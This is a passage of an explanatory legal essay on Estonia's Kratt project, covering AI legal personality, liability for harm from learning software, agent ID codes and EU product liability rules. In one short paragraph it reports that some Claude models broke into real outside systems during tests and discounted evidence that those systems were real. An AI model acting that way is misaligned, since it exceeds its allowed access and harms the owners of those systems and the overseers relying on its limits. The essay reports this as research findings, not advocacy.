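# Estonia's Kratt legal analysis: AI liability, legal personality and automated administrative decisions

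## The Kratt project and the questions put to its lawyers

In 2018 and 2019, the Estonian government's Kratt project examined where the country could use artificial intelligence, what the state should pay for, and whether existing law was adequate. An expert group of officials, academics and company representatives ran the project, and a working group made up largely of lawyers took on the legal question. The working group saw no need for a special statute on AI, a "kratt act", and proposed smaller changes to existing laws. Some of these took years. For example, Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, amended the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how authorities decide individual cases, in June 2026.

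Estonia had faced a similar choice in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when it began to move its public services online, according to Nyman-Metcalf in *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison*. Lawmakers treated technology as a tool and wrote it into general statutes instead of passing acts about particular technologies. AI tested that approach because a program that learns can reach results that nobody programmed into it.

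### What a kratt is

In Estonian folklore, a kratt is a creature that its master builds from hay or old household implements to bring home treasure. According to e-Estonia, which promotes the country's digital state, the master could also order it to do menial or wicked chores. The government borrowed the word for AI applications, partly to make the technology less forbidding to non-experts and partly as a warning. Siim Sikkut, who chaired the expert group, wrote in the foreword to the report of Estonia's AI Taskforce (2019) that the kratts of folklore do harm when nobody watches them. He added that a third of Estonians believed modern kratts could bring many benefits, and that 67% expected the country to be rather careful with them.

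The project's name implies that someone is always legally responsible for what a kratt does, because a kratt in the stories always has a master. The lawyers had to find out, among other things, whether this is also true of software.

When the government announced the project in March 2018, it described kratts as "fully autonomous information systems". By May 2019 the group had settled on a more modest definition: a practical application that uses AI technologies in the narrow sense to perform a specific function. Narrow AI can do only a limited task, as a customer-service chatbot does. The group set aside "strong" AI, which could solve any task much as a human would, because no such system existed. A kratt may be pure software or part of a robot, a drone or a driverless car. According to the group, it differs from ordinary software because the programmer does not lay down the logic step by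 step, and the kratt has to find the right solution through machine learning.

Lawyers on the project also used the term "autonomous agent". *Kuidas elada koos krattidega?* ("How to live with kratts?") (Kerikmäe, Minn and Pärgmäe, 2019) defines it as an entity that perceives and affects its environment and draws logical conclusions from its knowledge and its rules of behaviour. The definition comes from a textbook co-written by Kuldar Taveter, who was a member of the legal working group. The English report uses "kratt", "agent" and "autonomous agent" more or less interchangeably.

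By May 2019 Estonian public bodies were using or testing 16 AI solutions, known as kratts. One checked whether farmers had mowed the meadows for which they received support, another profiled jobseekers and suggested vacancies, and a third predicted where the police should send highway patrols. None made decisions on its own, so the lawyers were working ahead of practice, at least for learning systems.

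The definition of a "kratt" as a system that is autonomous and able to learn fits simpler software badly. The taskforce's own example of an automatic decision was a speeding fine based on a speed camera photograph, which can rest entirely on fixed rules. A wrong fine does the driver the same harm whether or not the program can learn. The Ministry of Justice addressed this a year later in a paper on future legislation, *Algoritmiliste süsteemide mõjude reguleerimise väljatöötamise kavatsus* (Justiitsministeerium, 2020). The paper kept "kratt" for autonomous systems that can learn and adopted "algorithmic systems" as the wider term, because algorithms without AI can also affect fundamental rights.

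### Who did the work

The Government Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications launched the project. Riigikantselei's *Estonia will have an artificial intelligence strategy* (2018) announced it on 27 March 2018. Accounts differ on when the expert group started. Nyman-Metcalf gives March, while the Ministry of Justice wrote that the two bodies convened the group in August. Most likely, they launched the project publicly in spring and the group first met in late summer.

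Sikkut, the chair, was the economic ministry's deputy secretary general for IT and telecommunications. The group included officials from several ministries and agencies, researchers from three universities, and people from the technology firms Veriff and MindTitan. The consultancy EY supported the group and prepared its report.

The group's first task under its original mandate was to prepare a bill that would allow kratts "in all areas of life", make the law clear and provide for supervision. Marten Kaevats, an adviser at the Government Office, explained that this would be hard because even the creator of an AI system is not always sure why the algorithm made a certain decision. The familiar chain of cause and effect is then missing, and Kaevats asked who is responsible for the results.

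The Government Office held a tender for the analysis in October 2018. Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech) carried out the work with the law firm Tehver & Partnerid between December 2018 and April 2019. Kerikmäe and colleagues describe three stages. The team first searched existing legislation for rules that would cause trouble, then assessed impacts and tried to forecast later problems, and finally worked on the groundwork for a possible bill. Throughout, it compared Estonia with countries that have similar legal systems and checked its ideas against European Union law to avoid duplicating it. It chose to work across the whole legal system rather than sector by sector.

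Reet Pärgmäe, a project manager at TalTech, headed the legal working group. Estonia's AI Taskforce lists fourteen members from the university, including the law professors Tanel Kerikmäe and Katrin Nyman-Metcalf and some software researchers. The attorney Jaanus Tehver came from the law firm. Ten ministries, the tax authority, the telecoms company Telia and a few smaller technology firms also had people in the group. The list includes no court or consumer organisation, although the questions cover judicial review and injured customers.

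### The documents

"The Kratt report" can refer to either of two texts from May 2019. The full version, in Estonian, is Riigikantselei's *Eesti tehisintellekti kasutuselevõtu eksperdirühma aruanne* ("Report of the expert group on the uptake of artificial intelligence in Estonia"). The English version is an abridgement that keeps the original chapter numbers, so it jumps from chapter 2 to chapter 6. Its five-page legal part, chapter 6.4, mostly states conclusions and gives little of the reasoning behind them.

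The legal group also produced its own work, including a twelve-page paper in English by nine of its members, *1st Report on Legal Framework and Analysis Related to Autonomous Intelligent Technologies* (2019). Two members, Kerikmäe and Tehver (2019), presented the legal questions at a conference on kratts in Tallinn on 30 January 2019, in *Autonoomsete intelligentsete tehnoloogiate kasutamisega seotud õiguslikud küsimused*. An essay by Kerikmäe, Minn and Pärgmäe appeared later that year in the legal journal *Õiguskeel*. It is short, but its wording is clearer than the English report's on several points.

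None of these texts was law or government policy. In a conference presentation, *Enter e-Estonia*, Sikkut (2019) gave 28 May 2019 as the planned date for the public launch of the group's proposals. On 5 June the e-Estonia Council, the government committee for digital affairs, approved the action plan, according to Estonian World's *Estonia approves the action plan for implementing AI*. On 25 July the cabinet adopted the resulting programme, with at least €10 million in funding, as *Estonia's national artificial intelligence strategy 2019-2021* (Government of the Republic of Estonia, 2019). The strategy repeats the lawyers' view that the basics of the legal system need no fundamental change. It also tasks the Ministry of Justice with sending parliament a "kratt-law" package by June 2020.

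Estonia never enacted a "Kratt law", though the label has caused some confusion, and e-Estonia has even referred to a "2018 algorithmic-liability law, aka, Kratt law". The ministry's paper of August 2020 was a statement of legislative intent, a step that comes before a bill. By 1 December, Kerikmäe and two co-authors were writing for the public broadcaster ERR under the headline "The kratt law was put on hold" (*Kratiseadus pandi ootele*).

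### Three aims for legislation

The legal group sorted the options for lawmakers under three aims. The first was to remove outdated rules that ignore kratts or make them impossible to use. The group's standard example is a requirement that someone sign a document, which is only an obstacle if no person needs to look at the document. But the group said lawmakers should drop such requirements only where the values of society and the protection of people's rights allow the task to be done without a human.

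The second aim was legal clarity. This requires rules that a court can apply when a case involves a kratt, including rules that settle who is liable, to what extent, and in what shares.

The third aim was to restrict the development and use of kratts, but only to the extent that significant harm to people, communities or society would otherwise be likely. This condition is clear in the Estonian text by Kerikmäe and colleagues but garbled in the English translation. Under it, people are free to build and use kratts by default, and the state must justify each restriction.

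The first aim loosens the law while the third tightens it, and the group did not say how to judge when harm becomes "significant". Most of its proposals served the first two aims. The clearest exception was a proposal to make it a crime to create a kratt that endangers property or the environment. The wider Estonian discussion also favoured adoption. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020*, an outside review by a group that monitors automated decisions, found that the discussion was mostly about benefits.

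In August 2020, Estonia's Ministry of Justice (Justiitsministeerium) listed algorithm failures in other countries. In Sweden, a faulty algorithm had stopped payments to 70,000 unemployed people. In Houston, a school employer that had used an algorithm in dismissing teachers could not explain to a court how the algorithm worked, and argued that the technology was outside its control. The ministry concluded that it would be unfair to leave the people affected to guard against such risks themselves, and that the state has the duty to regulate.

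### The legal ideas involved

*Legal personality* is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. Humans and companies have it. A bakery company, for example, can own a delivery van, owe money for flour and be sued, while the van can do none of these things. The taskforce's English report uses the term "subject of law status" for legal personality. In 2017, Estonian officials discussed a "robot-agent" status somewhere between that of a company and that of an object such as the van.

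*Attribution* is the legal rule for treating an act as that of a particular person or authority. When a shop assistant sells a coat, the sale binds the shop. If the shop's software accepts an order at an absurd price, the law must establish just as clearly whose acceptance that was.

Even then, it is unsettled who pays for damage and on what ground. Under *fault-based liability*, a person owes compensation only after acting wrongfully and culpably, like a cyclist who reads messages while riding and scrapes a parked car. *Strict liability*, which the taskforce also called risk liability, covers dangerous things and activities and does not require fault. If a tyre bursts on a well-kept car and the car hits a pedestrian, the keeper pays even though nobody was careless. *Product liability* falls on the manufacturer of a defective product, such as a kettle that scalds the buyer when its handle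 comes off. Fault-based liability is the hardest to apply to software that learns, because such software can do damage even when its developer and user have both taken reasonable care.

In public law, an *administrative act* is an authority's binding decision in an individual case, such as a permit to build a garage. Some of these decisions follow almost mechanically from the facts, while others require judgment. Suppose a garden wall leans over a pavement. Estonia's Law Enforcement Act allows an authority to order the person responsible to remove a danger, but the official may weigh the cost and urgency and decide that an informal letter is enough. This power to choose is called *discretion*. The official must also decide whether the wall is a "danger" at all. "Danger" is an *undefined legal concept*, a statutory term that someone has to interpret afresh for each case. Another is "overriding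 public interest" in the Water Act.

Estonia's Ministry of Justice quoted the 2019 yearbook of the Estonian courts on why laws are hard to automate. Public power must follow the law exactly, so a human or a learning system has to turn the statute into an algorithm before a program can decide. But a large share of legal rules cannot be reduced to unambiguous variables. Human language is vague, and legislators also deliberately leave officials room to deal with situations nobody foresaw, such as a new borderline tax avoidance scheme.

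### Three tasks

Members of the legal group asked whether an algorithm could count as an unfair standard term in a consumer contract, and what to do when a kratt learns bad things on its own. Their proposals eventually covered six areas of law, including criminal liability, competition and tax.

One question was whether a kratt could ever hold rights and duties itself, or remains a human tool however much freedom its user gives it. Another was who should pay when a kratt causes harm, since its creator, manufacturer and user can each blame the others, and a public authority can blame its supplier or bad data. The last concerned the authority's own decisions. Estonian administrative law was based on the assumption that an official acts at several steps of a case, so the lawyers had to say which of those steps a machine could take over, what the authority must then tell the person affected,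 and who would review the decision if that person objected.

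## Deciding whether an algorithm should be a legal person

### The options in 2017

Estonia's debate about a legal status for machines grew out of self-driving cars. A report for the Government Office, finished in October 2017, covered the rules highly automated vehicles would need. Its drafters did not want parliament to write a new law for every new machine, so they proposed rules for "intelligent robots" in general and treated the car as one example. They defined an intelligent robot as one that can operate entirely without human control, choosing its actions and judging their consequences from information about its surroundings. Pihlakas (2018) collected the report's passages on status and liability in *Vastutuse omistamise tehnoloogiate teemaga seonduvad väljavõtted “kratiseaduse” raportist* ("Excerpts from the 'kratt law' report on technologies for attributing responsibility"). Roland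 Pihlakas was also a member of the Kratt project's legal working group.

The drafters offered four scenarios. To see how they differ, suppose a delivery robot detects that its battery is failing and orders a new one from a shop.

In the most ambitious scenario, an owner could make a robot a *robot-agent* by entering it in a public register. The robot-agent would have a limited capacity to hold rights or conclude transactions. It would be neither a thing nor a person, and courts would apply the rules for one or the other as the case required. An unregistered robot would remain an object, and its keeper would be strictly liable for it as a source of increased danger.

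A more modest scenario kept the robot legally a thing, roughly as the law treats animals, but changed the rules on how people express consent. The owner could agree to the purchase through the robot, and the contract would be valid even though the owner never saw the order. Another scenario gave the robot no role in contracts. Parliament would instead pass a robotics act that defined intelligent robots and set out the rights, duties and liability of manufacturers and keepers. The drafters pointed to South Korea, which had passed a statute on intelligent robots in 2008. The narrowest scenario changed only the law on motor vehicles and left the battery order to ordinary contract law.

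Estonia could also have done nothing. The drafters accepted that courts can often reach fair results in cases involving new technology by interpreting old statutes, and they wanted to regulate "as little as possible and as much as necessary".

None of the scenarios gave the robot full legal personality like that of a company. The drafters were convinced that this was neither necessary nor sensible for the foreseeable future, because even a very intelligent robot pursues a goal set by its manufacturer or keeper. They concluded that the robot legally represents someone.

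Most of the detail in the robot-agent proposal concerned contracts. The drafters borrowed from the rules for children and for adults under guardianship. The keeper could act as a guardian for all transactions that the robot may not conclude alone, or could consent to a transaction beforehand or approve it afterwards. Under a "pocket money rule", the keeper could also set aside a sum for the robot to spend freely. A real-time register would show the limits. If a delivery robot had an allowance of €300, a shop could check this and safely sell it a €120 battery, but a €900 order would be void unless the keeper approved it.

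Even the boldest Estonian proposal left liability for damage with humans and companies rather than the robot-agent. The drafters saw no reason to recognise the robot-agent as capable of a civil wrong or criminal guilt, since the law would take account of its behaviour only in the interests of its keeper.

### The case for a status

Little of this reached the international press. IBTimes UK's *Estonia working on legislation to give robots and AI legal status*, citing a Bloomberg interview, reported that the economic ministry was considering the robot-agent status. Siim Sikkut, who later chaired the Kratt expert group, saw advantages in the idea and said Estonia could be "one of the trailblazers". The law firm in charge of the legal analysis objected that giving robots rights and responsibilities "goes against Europe's humanist history of law".

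That objection rests on tradition and does not answer the best arguments for legal personality, which the 2017 drafters took from the legal literature. A robot that learns can make decisions unconnected to the wishes of its owner, trainer or designer, which makes fault hard to establish. The law also already gives rights and duties to companies, which are not human. The EU's RoboLaw guidelines of 2014 accepted that robots might in limited cases have a status similar to a company's, so that they could be parties to contracts. A proposal to the European Parliament went further and called for the most sophisticated robots to become "electronic persons" that would compensate for the damage they cause.

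The contractual half of this case is stronger than the comparison with companies. A shop that receives an order from a machine needs to know whether the order binds anyone, and it could find out from a public register of limits. The drafters' answer to the comparison was that a company can act only because humans represent it.

### The reasoning of 2019

The Kratt lawyers chose none of the new statuses. According to Estonia's AI Taskforce, the lawyers argued that kratts are human tools and will remain so for the foreseeable future. Kratts perform tasks that humans set and express human intention directly or indirectly, even when humans appear to have given them a great deal of freedom. There are also no known "super agents" that operate independently and have intentions of their own. The lawyers concluded that the law should continue to address humans. They added that making an AI a subject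 of law would create "illusionary legal certainty" and would not solve the problem of liability.

The group also rejected the comparison with animals for the time being. An animal does not have a human's legal status, but the law protects it to some extent for its own sake. The 2017 drafters had already considered two reasons for the comparison. An animal's keeper is liable without fault, which might fill a gap where neither strict liability nor product liability applied, and a ban on mistreating robots might protect human morals. But they noted warnings in the literature that machines have no sensations, instincts or will like an animal's. The comparison also fails for a kratt that consists only of software, because a "thing" in Estonian civil law is a physical object.

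The expert group left open the possibility that independent agents could exist one day, but saw no justification for regulating something that had not yet happened.

The taskforce gave the same two premises, that kratts are tools and that no super agents exist, as its reasons for not writing a separate "kratt act". They do not quite support that conclusion. Cars are tools too, and that does not make a traffic act unnecessary. The robotics act in the 2017 report would have applied only to humans and companies, so it was compatible with both premises. The real reasons against a kratt act were Estonia's habit of putting rules on technology into general statutes and the lawyers' belief that a handful of amendments would be enough.

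The rejection of a central register follows more closely from the rejection of legal personality. A company needs a register because registration brings it into existence, and the robot-agent would have needed one for the same reason. The taskforce rejected a register specifically for autonomous technologies "that do not have a subject of law status". It called such a register unreasonable anticipatory regulation and thought that open standards and information exchange could serve the same purpose.

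### Which steps depend on the technology

The premise about super agents is a factual claim that can stop being true. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026) that some of these models had broken into real outside systems during tests and had discounted evidence that the systems were real. It also reported that the models were still pursuing tasks people had given them, although recklessly.

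The claim that kratts express human intention combines a description of how kratts act with a rule that the user must accept what the kratt does. The description becomes less accurate as agents become more capable, because a person may set a goal without intending, or even imagining, how the software reaches it. The rule can still apply, since the law can bind people to consequences they did not foresee.

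The claim about liability hardly depends on the technology, since a more capable AI with no assets would be just as unable to pay damages. Suppose that a courier AI has a status like a company's and flies a parcel drone into a cyclist, whose treatment and lost earnings come to €200,000. The cyclist sues the AI and wins, but the AI owns nothing, because the drone is leased and customers pay the entrepreneur who set up the service. If the law shields the entrepreneur as it shields a company's shareholders, the cyclist bears the whole loss. If the cyclist may also sue the entrepreneur or the manufacturer, the AI's personality has only added a defendant who cannot pay. The certainty is illusory in the sense that it is clear whom to sue but not where the money will come from.

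An advocate of personality can reply that the state should not register an AI without capital or insurance. Compulsory capital of €50,000 would cover a quarter of the cyclist's loss. Compulsory insurance of €1 million would cover all of it, but the state can require the entrepreneur to insure the drone without making it a person, as it requires the keepers of cars to insure them. The taskforce saw room for voluntary or compulsory liability insurance where human control is limited and the risk is high. A compensation fund for people harmed by robots, which the 2017 drafters also mentioned, would not require the robots to be persons either.

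Legal personality would make a difference when the damage exceeds the policy limit. If the accident had cost €3 million, an entrepreneur without limited liability would owe the €2 million that the insurance didn't cover. If the algorithm were a legal person, the cyclist would bear that loss instead. Some advocates may want this result, because limited liability encourages people to invest in risky ventures. But the entrepreneur can already limit their liability by running the courier service through an ordinary company.

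This answer is not enough in one case, where an agent controls its own money and has no traceable owner. Creditors would want to sue the agent directly, and a legal status would help them reach its assets. But compulsory registration and insurance would work badly here, because an owner who hides has no reason to register the agent or pay its premiums. In the 2019 argument, personality is also purely a way of allocating duties and losses. If an AI had interests that deserved protection, the empty account would be irrelevant, and the lawyers would have needed a different argument.

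### A general statute from Brussels

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies directly in Estonia and is close to the general statute that Estonia had declined to write. It bans some uses of AI and attaches duties to others according to their risk. These duties fall mainly on "providers", who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and on "deployers", who use them. Both are people, companies or public bodies. European lawmakers therefore agreed with the Kratt lawyers that the law should address those behind the machine, but not that general law with a few amendments would be enough.

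The Act also requires providers to register many high-risk systems in an EU database. The taskforce thought this kind of central register premature, though the Act uses a different test for entry. Registration depends on what people use a system for, such as screening job applicants, rather than its degree of autonomy.

### Codes for AI agents

Estonia seemed to return to the question of legal status on 17 June 2026. In the Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a plan for "AI ID codes". An agent would act for a person, company or organisation within limits that others could check. Its user might allow it only to view data, to prepare a document or to make payments up to a set amount. Michal said it must be clear who acts for whom, with what rights, and who is ultimately responsible.

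Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, corrected a Bloomberg headline that read "Estonia to grant AI bots legal rights with personal ID numbers". In his personal essay *Built for Delegation*, Ilves (2026) explained that Estonia's plan gives AI agents no new rights and no legal personality.

Every Estonian resident has a personal code. The code is not secret, and state registers, banks and pharmacies use it to identify the person a record is about. It also lets people act for one another. For example, an accountant files a company's tax return under her own identity, with rights the company has given her, so the tax authority can see that she is not the owner and what she is allowed to do. When an AI agent files the return with the owner's login, the authority sees only the owner.

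The design Ilves described would give the owner an additional code in the same format but from a separate series, probably beginning with 9. The code would be listed in a separate register and linked to its owner, who could use it for one agent or for dozens. It would identify what machines do on a person's behalf, and no individual program would hold rights or duties.

Government bodies had 12 days to comment on the bill that followed, and practitioners, state bodies and lawyers criticised it, according to Деловые ведомости's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026). Only the Government Office, and no ministry, had approved it by the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). The IT company Cybernetica, which helped to design Estonia's digital state, sent 11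 pages of comments and called the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, pointed out that registering an agent does not make it secure. The agent would also need authentication and a means of signing about as strong as an Estonian ID card.

By then the ministry had narrowed the plan. At first only individuals will be able to register an agent, and only one each. The minister responsible, Liina Vahtras, also said the codes would not give agents identities of their own, a clear retreat from the language used in June.

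On 12 November 2026, the government approved the bill creating a code for AI agents. According to Äripäev's *Valitsus kiitis heaks kriitikat pälvinud AI-agentide agendikoodi loomise* (2026), the bill is meant to show whether a person or that person's agent carried out an act, and to link the agent's acts to a specific human. Teige reported in *Estonia's Code for AI* (2026) that the bill amends the Public Information Act. The code still needs the Riigikogu's approval.

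An agent code is thus a register entry, not a legal status. It resembles the 2017 register of robot-agents, but registration there would have given the robot limited legal capacity, whereas the code gives the agent none. The code departs only partly from the taskforce's advice against a central register, because registration is voluntary and each entry is tied to a person. The Kratt lawyers wanted the law to treat a kratt's acts as its user's, and the code would help prove who that user is.

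Making an algorithm a legal person would not prove that its user had agreed to what it did. *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, a project of Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA), is working on ways to verify an agent's authority and trace its actions. Without them, a shop that received an order for a €900 battery could look up whose agent had placed the order, but not whether the owner had capped the agent's spending at €300.

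## Finding who is liable when an algorithm causes harm

The Kratt lawyers did not want an algorithm itself to be liable, so an injured person has to find a human, a company or a public body that is. Estonia's AI Taskforce thought Estonian law already had fair ways to divide the loss when several parties were involved.

Suppose a grocery company makes deliveries with robots that weigh 35 kg and travel at 6 km/h. Their navigation software learns from each trip. One robot swerves around a puddle and knocks over a pedestrian, who breaks a wrist. Treatment and lost earnings come to €14,000 and fair compensation for pain to €6,000, so the pedestrian's claim is worth €20,000. The collision also ruins €40 worth of groceries.

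### Whose act it was

The taskforce wanted the law to treat what a kratt does in private dealings as the act of its user. The company could then not dismiss what the robot did as its own act, even though nobody there had told it to swerve. In their Estonian essay, Kerikmäe and colleagues thought a general rule of this kind only "worth considering" for people and companies but necessary for public authorities. They argued that it would increase trust in the state and in kratts.

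Neither text explains who the user is when the customer chose the destination, the company sent the robot out, and the developer may change its behaviour every night with an update. *Artificial Intelligence and Non-Contractual Liability* (Luik and Kinkar, 2025) points out that a 2020 European Parliament resolution was more precise. The resolution, which never became binding law, described a "frontend operator", who benefits from the system and has some control over its risk, and a "backend operator", who continuously defines the system's features and supplies data and essential support. The grocery company would be a frontend operator, and the developer probably a backend operator.

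Even with a clear rule on attribution, the company would not automatically be liable, because the injured person would still need a legal ground for the claim. For example, someone who faints without warning and knocks over a passer-by has caused the injury but may not be liable for it.

### The possible claims

The company promised the customer intact groceries and did not deliver them, so it has broken the contract and owes €40. The pedestrian has no contract with anyone involved.

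A claim based on fault depends on how carefully the company behaved. Section 1050 of the Law of Obligations Act helps the pedestrian a little by requiring whoever unlawfully caused the damage to prove they were not at fault. The company would probably owe the full €20,000 if it had ignored three reports of robots swerving at puddles, but it might owe nothing if it had serviced the robot, installed every update and watched for problems.

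Strict liability would make that care irrelevant. Under section 1056, whoever controls a major source of danger must pay for the harm it causes. Something counts as such a source if it may cause major or frequent damage even when a specialist handles it with due care. The pedestrian's lawyer could argue that software that learns meets this test. The company could answer that its robot is slower than a bicycle and seldom hurts anyone. A court could reasonably decide either way.

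The pedestrian could also sue the manufacturer under the rules on defective products, in section 1061 and the sections after it. The pedestrian would not have to show that the manufacturer was careless, but would have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the fall.

### Why strict liability was left to the courts

The taskforce's guiding principle was that those who benefit from self-learning software should bear the risks of its errors, even if the system is unpredictable. The grocery company saves on couriers' wages and, unlike the pedestrian, can spread the cost of an accident over many deliveries. If it makes 100,000 deliveries a year and has one accident like this, the €20,000 adds 20 cents to the cost of each delivery.

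The principle is a good reason not to leave the loss with the pedestrian, but it gives little help in deciding who else should bear it. The manufacturer and the developer also earn money from the robot, and the customer gets cheaper groceries. The principle also does not create liability by itself. If a court does not regard the robot as a major source of danger, a careful company pays nothing, however much it benefits.

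The taskforce nevertheless saw no immediate need for a special rule on kratts as a source of increased danger. In its view, software is not dangerous in itself. Lawyers in many countries associate sources of increased danger with motor vehicles, buildings, nuclear power plants and a few kinds of equipment, such as main switchboards, which have little in common with a chatbot. Since the market for kratts was only starting to develop, the taskforce wanted lawyers to argue the point in each case and judges to decide it.

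Leaving the courts to clarify the law avoids a statutory list that new technology would soon make outdated. But the first victims have to pay for the lawsuits that clarify it, and a company can settle a €20,000 claim out of court to avoid an unfavourable precedent. Suitable cases may also be rare because Estonia is a small country.

The taskforce thought strict liability should be considered for medical applications and service robots, at least where lasting harm such as injury or death was possible. It drew an analogy with the rules on keeping animals, road surfaces and pharmacy. This favours the pedestrian, since a delivery robot is arguably a service robot.

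Kerikmäe and colleagues called kratts that count as a source of greater danger "superkratts", and wanted further analysis of how to define them. Confusingly, they also used the word for a hypothetical agent with a will of its own, although a diagnostic program can be a source of greater danger without having a will. They suggested widening the legal definition of healthcare services to include procedures that a kratt carries out without a doctor.

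### Defences and the final bill

According to the taskforce, a strictly liable company can avoid liability only in cases of *force majeure*. The Law of Obligations Act defines this as a circumstance that the debtor could not influence and could not reasonably have been expected to foresee or avoid. A puddle does not qualify, but a lightning strike that disabled the robot's sensors might.

The manufacturer has a different defence under section 1064, known as the state-of-the-art or development-risk defence. It is not liable if it proves that, given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time it put the product on the market, nobody could have discovered the defect. This suits makers of learning software, because dangerous behaviour may appear only after thousands of trips. The 1985 EU directive behind the Estonian rule allowed countries to drop the defence, and the taskforce counted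 five that had done so at least in part.

Suppose the court holds the grocery company strictly liable, and its insurer pays the pedestrian €20,000. An expert attributes three-quarters of the accident to a software defect and a quarter to dirty sensors that the company should have cleaned. The insurer can then try to recover €15,000 from the manufacturer. If the manufacturer proves that the defect was undiscoverable, the insurer bears the whole €20,000.

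The taskforce's English report garbles this last stage, saying that users may share liability with developers or manufacturers "irrespective of" a breach of duty. In the Estonian essay, sharing depends on whether the developers or manufacturers breached their own duties, which makes more sense.

Kerikmäe and colleagues report that the analysis found that insurance reduces risks and encourages innovation. But liability insurance pays only if the insured person is liable. If the court refuses to apply strict liability, the company proves that it was careful, and the manufacturer proves that the defect was undiscoverable, the pedestrian bears the entire loss, which the guiding principle was meant to prevent.

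### When a city runs the robot

Now suppose that a city government uses the same robot to deliver official notices, and everything else stays the same. The State Liability Act applies because the robot is helping to exercise public power. Under the taskforce's proposal, the law would treat the swerve as the city's act, so the city could not escape liability by blaming a developer's mistake or a supplier's bad map data.

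The city would also have to show that it had taken enough precautions before and during the robot's use. If it had not, the taskforce wanted the law to treat the damage as wrongfully caused. Section 9 of the Act makes compensation for pain and suffering depend on fault. If the city acted unlawfully, the pedestrian could claim the €14,000 for treatment and lost earnings, but would also need to establish fault to receive the other €6,000. For some kinds of damage, the Act provides compensation even when an authority acted lawfully.

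The proposal would not stop the city from suing its supplier afterwards, but it would keep the pedestrian out of that dispute. If the robot were carrying lunches sold by the city's canteen, ordinary civil law would apply instead, because the state is liable for its private dealings like anyone else. If an algorithm produced a wrong decision rather than a physical injury, the person affected could seek annulment of the decision as well as compensation.

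### Gaps in proof and criminal law

The taskforce found existing law mostly sufficient, but it warned about the burden of proof. An injured consumer had to prove the damage, an unlawful act and the causal link between them, which could be technologically impossible. The pedestrian faces the same problem. The robot's logs belong to companies with an interest in defeating the claim, and an expert might charge €8,000 to interpret them. Few people would risk that much on a claim for €20,000. The taskforce wanted lawmakers to review the burden of proof but did not draft a new rule.

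In criminal law, the problem was how to attribute an offence to a person. Someone can commit an offence through another person, for example by giving an unsuspecting courier a bomb to deliver. Kerikmäe and colleagues explained that under Estonian law only a human could be the instrument in such a case. They expected that allowing kratts to count as instruments too would solve most problems of attribution.

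That seems optimistic. Someone who steers a robot into an enemy by remote control is using it much like a club, and the law hardly needs a new concept for that. The extension would help more if a person told a kratt to get rid of a competitor's couriers and let the software choose the method. Even then, the prosecutor would have to prove what the person intended. Treating the grocery company's robot as an instrument would not make its swerve an intentional assault.

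For companies, the lawyers proposed attributing the act to both the company and the manager or other competent person with the most immediate control over the kratt's use. The taskforce's proposed offence of creating a dangerous kratt covers threats to property and the environment but, oddly, not to people, and Kerikmäe and colleagues do not mention it in their essay.

It is unclear whether parliament enacted the attribution rules or any of the criminal-law proposals. The "kratt-law" package stalled in 2020, and five years later Luik and Kinkar were still analysing civil liability for autonomous vehicles using the general concepts of fault, strict liability and force majeure.

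### The new product liability rules

The Kratt lawyers advised Estonia to wait for the European Commission on product liability. The result was Directive 2024/2853, which replaces the 1985 directive. Under a version tabled in the European Parliament, liability without fault should apply to all movable goods, including software, whether or not it is built into something else. This changes less in Estonia than in some other countries, because section 1063 of the Law of Obligations Act already treats computer software as a product.

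The rules on proof change more. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove one. The claimant still has to show that the defect or the link is likely, and the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence and, where appropriate, present it in an understandable form. The pedestrian might then get a readable account of why the robot swerved, and might not need the €8,000 expert. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological injury and the loss or corruption of data.

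Directive (EU) 2024/2853 keeps the state-of-the-art defence, but countries may depart from it under certain conditions. Finland will continue to exclude it. In Estonia, a consultation reply of March 2025, *Vastus Teie kirjale direktiivi (EL) 2024/2853 ülevõtmise kohta* ("Reply to your letter on the transposition of Directive (EU) 2024/2853"), cautioned that even a partial departure would require an economic analysis of whether stricter liability might hold back Estonian companies' product development. The directive narrows the defence for software. The relevant knowledge extends beyond what people knew on the day of sale to what they could discover while the manufacturer still controlled the product, for instance through updates.

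Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In late summer, Reed Smith listed Estonia among seven countries that had taken initial steps but published no draft. The government expected to send parliament a bill in September, but it is unclear whether it did. A delay would disadvantage the pedestrian, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on a private manufacturer. An Estonian court would have to apply the existing statute, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as the statute's wording allowed.

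The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so a robot sold in 2025 remains under the old ones. But Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a later substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules. If a robot's software changes every night, the main dispute could be whether those changes have done so.

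None of this helps the pedestrian prove that the grocery company was at fault. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for such claims, which would have given injured people access to evidence and let courts presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the AI system did. The Commission later withdrew it, and Luik and Kinkar blame its failure on differences between national legal systems. The withdrawal also affects people whose loss does not involve a defective product in the usual sense, such as an applicant whom a company's recruitment software rejects because of her sex.

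The proposal may return in some form. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagree about reviving the rules. One Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." In October 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reported renewed calls for legislation after incidents involving AI agents, some during testing and before commercial release. Product liability fits those cases badly if nobody has yet put the system on the market or into service.

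### Driverless cars as a test

Cars are the best test of the 2019 finding because Estonia already has both strict liability and compulsory insurance for them. Luik and Kinkar, both practising attorneys, examined vehicles that can drive themselves in most or all conditions. They divided the additional risks of these vehicles into driver or operator mistakes, vehicle or software faults, and outside interference such as hacking.

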